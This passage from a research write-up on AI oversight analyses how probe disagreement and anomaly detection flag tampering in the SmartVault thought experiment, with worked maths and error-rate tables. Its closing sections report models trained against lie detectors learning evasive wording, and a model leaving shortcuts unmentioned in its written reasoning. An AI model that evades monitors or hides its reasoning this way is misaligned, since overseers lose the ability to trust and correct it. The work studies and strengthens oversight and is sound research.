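However, conflict cannot fully explain the hybrid's performance, because Bob's rule often gives the correct answer. If it does so on half of his questions, a detector that responded only to conflict would do no better than guessing on that half, so its AUROC could not exceed 0.75. The hybrid did much better on most sets, so it must also have responded to other features of the readings. One of these may have been the name in the prompt, the shortcut that Johnston and colleagues later tried to remove.

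Mallen and colleagues also tried a version of the distance that subtracts the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which had helped other researchers. It did slightly worse here, with averages between 0.88 and 0.91. Adding more kinds of data doesn't always help either, since EleutherAI saw no overall improvement from combining activations with attribution features.

### Conflict as one kind of anomaly

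An example with two probes shows how the Mahalanobis distance treats disagreement. Let z₁ and z₂ be their readings, with positive values meaning "the diamond is safe". On trusted cases, each reading has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.99. The distance d of a new case then satisfies

d² = (z₁ + z₂)² / 3.98 + (z₁ − z₂)² / 0.02.

The two denominators are the variances of the sum and the difference on trusted cases. The difference hardly varies there because the probes nearly always agree, so even a modest disagreement produces a large distance.

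| Case | Readings | Distance | Flagged at a threshold of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | (1, 1) | 1.0 | No |
| Perfect fake, one probe detects it | (1, −1) | 14.1 | Yes |
| The diamond is safe, both readings are extreme | (4, 4) | 4.0 | Yes |
| Perfect fake, both probes miss it | (1, 1) | 1.0 | No |
| Perfect fake, both probes detect it | (−1, −1) | 1.0 | No |

If the trusted readings follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 3 flags about 1 percent of them.

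This score accounts for how often the probes usually differ, whereas the spread rule flags any gap larger than a fixed threshold. If the probes' correlation on trusted cases were only 0.5, readings of (1, −1) would have a distance of 2 and would pass. Conflict between two probes that often differ is weak evidence of tampering, so this adjustment should prevent some false alarms. It works only if the trusted set is varied enough to include cases where the probes differ for harmless reasons.

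The readings (4, 4) are suspicious only because they are extreme. Flagging extreme readings could catch tampering that both probes misjudge, if the tampering also pushes their readings far outside the usual range. But a harder or less familiar plan might also produce extreme readings when the diamond is safe. Mallen and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason, since the detector trains on easy truthful cases and should also accept hard truthful ones.

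Ordinary agreement on a falsehood goes undetected because it produces the same readings as ordinary agreement on the truth. The quirky models do not test the worst version of this problem. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might always use a mechanism that does not track the truth, but give wrong answers only on questions nobody can check. Its readings on those questions could then look normal.

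The problem in the last row of the table is simpler to fix. Both probes correctly indicate a theft, but their agreement looks normal because the diamond is also missing in some trusted cases. Overseers should therefore check the probes' outputs as well as the distance, and reject any case where the footage looks fine but the probes output "missing".

Here too, the Mahalanobis distance can miss anomalies that fall between clusters. If the trusted readings cluster around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a new case at (0, 0), where neither probe favors an answer, has a distance of 0.

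### Asking why two sensors agree

None of this helps with a clever defense, which keeps the diamond safe in a way that never occurs in the trusted set. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post suggests using a second sensor. Suppose the diamond rests on a pressure plate in view of a camera. If nobody tries to steal it, or if a defense stops the robber, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is in place. If a robber takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors, the readings still agree, but because of the tampering. Christiano proposes finding the point where the causes of the two readings usually meet, and accepting agreement only if it arises through that point.

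The tiny network with a = s + u, b = s + v and output f = ab can illustrate the procedure. Let a be the camera reading, b the plate reading and s the state of the diamond, while u and v represent tampering with each sensor. Now split s into n + d, where n is the ordinary contribution and d is the effect of a clever defense. In every trusted case, d is 0. Three new inputs each give a = b = 3 and f = 9:

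| Input | Source of the agreement | Original attribution rule | Two-sensor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed vault: n = 3 | The diamond | Accepts | Accepts |
| Clever defense: d = 3 | The diamond | Flags | Accepts |
| Tampering: u = v = 3 | The two disturbances | Flags | Flags |

The original attribution rule flags the defense because an explanation of the trusted cases can leave out d. Without d, both readings should be 0, so that explanation doesn't account for both being 3.

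The two-sensor version also requires the explanation to account for each new reading separately. The explanation can no longer omit d, since the camera reading would then be 0 instead of 3. But once it includes the effect of d on the diamond, the usual links from the diamond to both sensors also explain why the readings agree, so the plan passes.

For the tampered input, the explanation must include the effect of u on the camera and of v on the plate. It may still omit their joint contribution to the output, uv, which accounts for almost nothing on trusted cases. The explanation then covers each reading but not their agreement, so the input is flagged. In Christiano's example, one robber tampers with both sensors, so the readings have a common cause. The tampering can still be flagged, because an explanation of the trusted cases can omit the small part of the correlation that robbers cause.

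Christiano thought the procedure looked plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation. Whether it works in general depends on how researchers define explanations and attribute outputs to them, so the Alignment Research Center had mostly set the procedure aside until it knew more.

The procedure also depends on the trusted set and the choice of sensors. If the diamond is present in every trusted case, neither reading varies with it, and there is no correlation to explain. Overseers would need cases where the diamond is openly absent, for instance because its owner has taken it out. The sensors should also share as little equipment as possible. If the camera and the plate send their data through the same computer, that computer is a common cause of both readings, as the diamond is. A robber who takes over the computer could then make the readings agree through a common cause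 already present in the trusted cases.

Accepting new reasons why the diamond is in place can let a swap go undetected. If a robber replaces the diamond with an atom-perfect replica, the camera and the plate both respond normally to a real diamond on the pedestal. A test that checks only the link from that diamond to the sensors would accept the swap. Detecting the swap would require further evidence that depends on the original diamond's history, such as a record of its position at every moment.

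### Asking why truth probes agree

Agreement between truth probes can also have different causes. Christiano and colleagues wanted to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. They suggested, among other things, estimating how likely a particular reason for consistency would be if the reporter correctly matched its answers to the predictor's model of the world, and comparing that with how likely it would be for a random reporter. If we know that a reporter searches for a consistent story, its consistency is little evidence of honesty.

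Combining this suggestion with the two-sensor idea gives a test for probes that agree. The test is an inference from the two proposals. Neither proposal contains it, and the experiments on quirky models and tampered measurements do not test it. Suppose two probes both output "safe" for a perfect fake. Overseers would ask what usually makes these probes agree. If the usual cause is the predictor's representation of the diamond, but that representation does not explain their agreement on the new case, overseers would reject the plan even though neither probe reported a theft.

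This fails if both probes are human simulators, because both then depend on the predicted footage. In trusted cases, the diamond determines the footage, which determines the readings. With a perfect fake, the robber determines the footage, which again determines the readings. The footage is the common cause of the two readings in both situations, so a test that traces causes back only that far detects nothing unusual. Tracing them further back would reveal the robber, but overseers would again need to decide where in a single chain of causes novelty stops being acceptable.

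Adding a direct translator would expose the theft, because its answer would conflict with the human simulators', but that conflict would also make the new test unnecessary. The test is most useful when no probe tracks the truth but the probes rely on different evidence. For example, one probe might read only the part of the predictor's state that forecasts the camera, and another only the part that forecasts the pressure plate. If a robber fakes both readings, both probes answer "safe", so a disagreement flag misses the theft. The new test flags it because the probes' agreement does not depend on the diamond being in place. If a clever defense keeps the diamond in place, the agreement does depend on it, and the plan passes.

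In this form, the test is essentially the two-sensor repair with probes in place of sensors. It could avoid two of the most serious errors at once: every probe missing a theft, and an anomaly detector rejecting a good plan.

Overseers might approximate the test by changing the predictor's internal state. They would find a part of that state that moves both readings together on trusted cases. For a new case, they would replace that part's value with one from a trusted case where the diamond is missing, then check whether both readings change. In the tiny network, suppose s = 0 represents a missing diamond. On an input with s = 3 and no tampering, changing s to 0 lowers both readings from 3 to 0. If u = v = 3 and s is already 0, the same replacement leaves both readings at 3.

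Finding the equivalent of s in a large predictor is the hard part. A predictor may also store the same fact in several places, so changing one copy might leave the readings unchanged even in a sound case and cause a false alarm.

### Two versions of the worst case

The attribution rule and the worst-case ensemble are built on the same logic, even though one examines mechanisms and the other examines answers. Let rᵢ be the probability that candidate i assigns to "missing". For thresholds t and τ, the two rules accept a new input x only if

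- for the ensemble, minᵢ (1 − rᵢ(x)) ≥ 1 − t
- for the attribution rule, min_S (share of the behavior on x that S explains) ≥ τ.

In the second rule, S ranges over the sets of reasons that explain nearly all of the behavior on trusted cases. Each rule keeps every hypothesis that fits those cases and relies on the most pessimistic one. The ensemble uses the candidate with the strongest alarm, and the attribution rule uses the set of reasons that explains the least.

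This similarity suggests another way to obtain candidates. Each plausible set of reasons defines a rule for judging new cases, which rates the diamond as safe to the extent that those reasons explain why it looks safe. The attribution rule is in effect a worst-case ensemble of all such rules. If tampering is rare enough in the trusted set, a complete explanation supplies a candidate that leaves out tampering, whereas an ensemble of trained probes may contain only human simulators.

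However, this ensemble can be enormous. If there are 1,000 equally important reasons and any ten can be omitted, there are more than 10²³ possible sets. Every additional hypothesis could raise a false alarm, and there are too many for anyone to remove the misleading ones by hand. With a dozen trained probes, overseers can at least inspect the one that raised the alarm and add trusted cases that show where it goes wrong.

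### Flagging on either signal or on both

Overseers who run the two methods separately have to decide what to do when only one of them raises a flag. Suppose probe disagreement misses 20 percent of tampering and wrongly flags 2 percent of sound plans, while anomaly detection misses 30 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent. If their errors are independent, flagging when either method fires gives

- misses: 0.20 × 0.30 = 6 percent
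- false alarms: 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9 percent.

Flagging only when both fire gives

- misses: 1 − 0.80 × 0.70 = 44 percent
- false alarms: 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 percent.

The choice matters more when tampering is rare. Out of 100,000 plans, suppose 100 involve tampering:

| Rule | Tampering plans caught | Sound plans flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe disagreement alone | 80 | 1,998 | 3.8% |
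| Anomaly detection alone | 70 | 4,995 | 1.4% |
| Either | 94 | 6,893 | 1.3% |
| Both | 56 | 100 | 36% |

The "either" rule suits overseers who can easily discard a plan and try another. The "both" rule is better for deciding when to start an investigation that takes substantial resources, but as the only safeguard it would miss nearly half of the tampering.

Assuming that the two methods' errors are independent is optimistic. If anomaly detection also misses every tampering plan that probe disagreement misses, the "either" rule still misses 20 percent, and the second method adds false alarms without catching anything new. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method no more accurate than existing sources of information can still be useful, as long as its errors are not correlated with those sources' errors.

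Some overlap in what the two methods miss seems unavoidable, because neither catches tampering that the predictor does not represent or tampering that has not yet taken effect. Suppose such cases make up 10 percent of all tampering, and the methods' errors are independent on the rest. If the methods still miss 20 and 30 percent of all tampering individually, flagging a case when either method does will miss about 12 percent, twice the 6 percent it would miss if all their errors were independent.

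A fair comparison also has to account for the extra false alarms from combining the methods. Overseers could use probe disagreement alone and lower its threshold until it wrongly flags the same share of sound plans, 6.9 percent. If the scores of sound and tampered cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, it would then miss about 8 percent of tampering, close to the 6 percent that two independent methods would miss. Adding a second method is therefore worthwhile mainly when the first misses tampering that a lower threshold would not catch. An ensemble made up only of human simulators has this problem because it gives a perfect fake the same score as a safe diamond.

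### Using one flag to sort the other's alarms

The two flags also provide information about what kind of problem a case involves. Suppose the footage looks fine and overseers have both results:

| Anomaly flag | Disagreement flag | Possible causes | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A normal case, or tampering that both methods miss | Accept, with occasional checks |
| No | Yes | A probe that relies on something incidental, or tampering that the explanation covers by mistake | Hold the plan and inspect the probe |
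| Yes | No | A clever defense, harmless tampering, or a theft that every probe misses | Hold the plan and inspect the mechanism |
| Yes | Yes | Tampering, or an unfamiliar situation that also confuses a probe | Reject |

Using agreement between the probes to clear anomalies would let overseers accept many clever defenses they would otherwise reject, but it would also approve every theft that all the probes miss, which is the type of case anomaly detection most needs to catch. Agreement should count for more if overseers know that at least one probe gave the right answer in similar staged thefts, or if they can show that the probes agree because of the diamond's actual state.

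Disagreement is more useful for setting priorities. If overseers can inspect only 50 of 500 anomalous plans, they could start with those where a probe also indicates that the diamond is missing. They would hold the other 450 plans instead of approving them.

Applying the methods one after the other also saves compute. A linear probe takes almost no compute to run, while a test of the underlying mechanism may require many additional runs of the model. Suppose overseers set the probes' threshold so low that they miss 5 percent of tampering but flag 20 percent of sound plans. They then run the flagged plans through a slower detector that misses 20 percent of tampering and flags 2 percent of sound plans. If the errors are independent, the sequence misses 24 percent of tampering and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of sound plans, and the slower detector has to examine only about a fifth of all plans.

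This saves computation but has the same weakness as the "both" rule, because plans the probes miss never reach the slower detector. Overseers could also send the slower detector a random sample of the plans that the probes passed. The sample would catch few individual thefts, but it could reveal a common type of tampering that the probes miss.

### Filtering cases and training against a flag

The error rates above assume that nobody is selecting or training for the ability to avoid the flag. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post about testing whole AI models, shows why this matters. In its example, 90 percent of developers' ideas for training an AI system produce a misaligned one. A test passes 90 percent of aligned systems and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones. If developers train systems without using the test and then discard those that fail, the odds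 that a system is aligned start at 10 to 90. A pass multiplies those odds by 9, so half of the systems they keep are aligned.

If developers instead add a penalty for failing the test during training, the result may be much worse. In the example, every misaligned system that fails the test is very similar to a misaligned one that passes, so training can remove the signs of misalignment with a small change and leave the misalignment in place. By the post's estimate, only about 10 percent of the resulting systems would be aligned, the same as with no test. Unlike the 50 percent figure, which follows from the example's assumptions, this estimate is a judgment about how training would behave.

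According to a footnote in the post, several decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good detector. Passing two independent tests of the same quality would multiply a system's odds of being aligned by 81, and 90 percent of the systems that passed both would be aligned. If the second test only repeated the first, the figure would stay at 50 percent.

Discarding the systems that fail does not guarantee ending up with an aligned one. If only 1 percent of systems are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, about 2 percent of those that pass will be aligned. One commenter on the post expects training ideas to succeed or fail together, in which case developers might discard one system after another without ever producing an aligned one.

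Training a model against a lie detector can make it more honest or teach it to evade the detector. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), the detector gave deceptive answers lie probabilities above 0.999 even when they were written in casual language, a foreign language or verse. After reinforcement learning, however, a model produced evasive wording and partial truths that scored much lower. The paper concludes that using a detector in training is safest when the detector is highly accurate and a strong penalty keeps the model close to an honest reference model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run that penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

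In the SmartVault, training the predictor against a flag would be especially risky. A linear probe reads one direction in the activations, so training could shift the predictor's representation of a theft away from that direction without changing its forecasts. The probe would then output "safe" even though the predictor still represented the theft elsewhere in its activations. Training against an anomaly detector could likewise make the computation behind a tampering forecast resemble the usual computation. Overseers can avoid both problems by training the predictor only to forecast accurately and using the flags only to reject plans.

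Rejecting flagged plans still creates some pressure toward undetected tampering if the system searches for the best plan. Suppose 10,000 plans look good, 100 of them involve tampering, and overseers use the "either" rule, which misses 6 percent of the tampering plans and wrongly flags 6.9 percent of the others. About 9,223 plans pass, of which 6 involve tampering. A plan picked at random from these has less than a 0.1 percent chance of involving tampering. But faked footage can look better than real footage. If the six tampering plans have the highest ratings, a system that always picks the top-rated plan will choose one of them. Overseers could reduce this risk by setting a standard for acceptable footage and choosing at random among the plans that meet it and pass both checks.

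Having two methods also lets overseers use one in training and save the other for checking the result. A reply to the post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some indirect measures of alignment are more useful in training and others are better held back, partly because developers need measures that weren't used in training to judge the result. For example, developers could train the planning system to avoid probe disagreement, then check its plans with an anomaly detector that wasn't used in training.

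If training teaches the system to evade probe disagreement completely, only the reserve method, anomaly detection, can still catch tampering. The "either" rule would then miss at least 30 percent of the remaining tampering, up from 6 percent, because anomaly detection alone misses 30 percent. It would miss more if plans that evade the probes also tend to look mechanistically normal. Researchers could measure this with staged tampering by training against one flag and then checking how much worse the other becomes at catching the tampering that remains.
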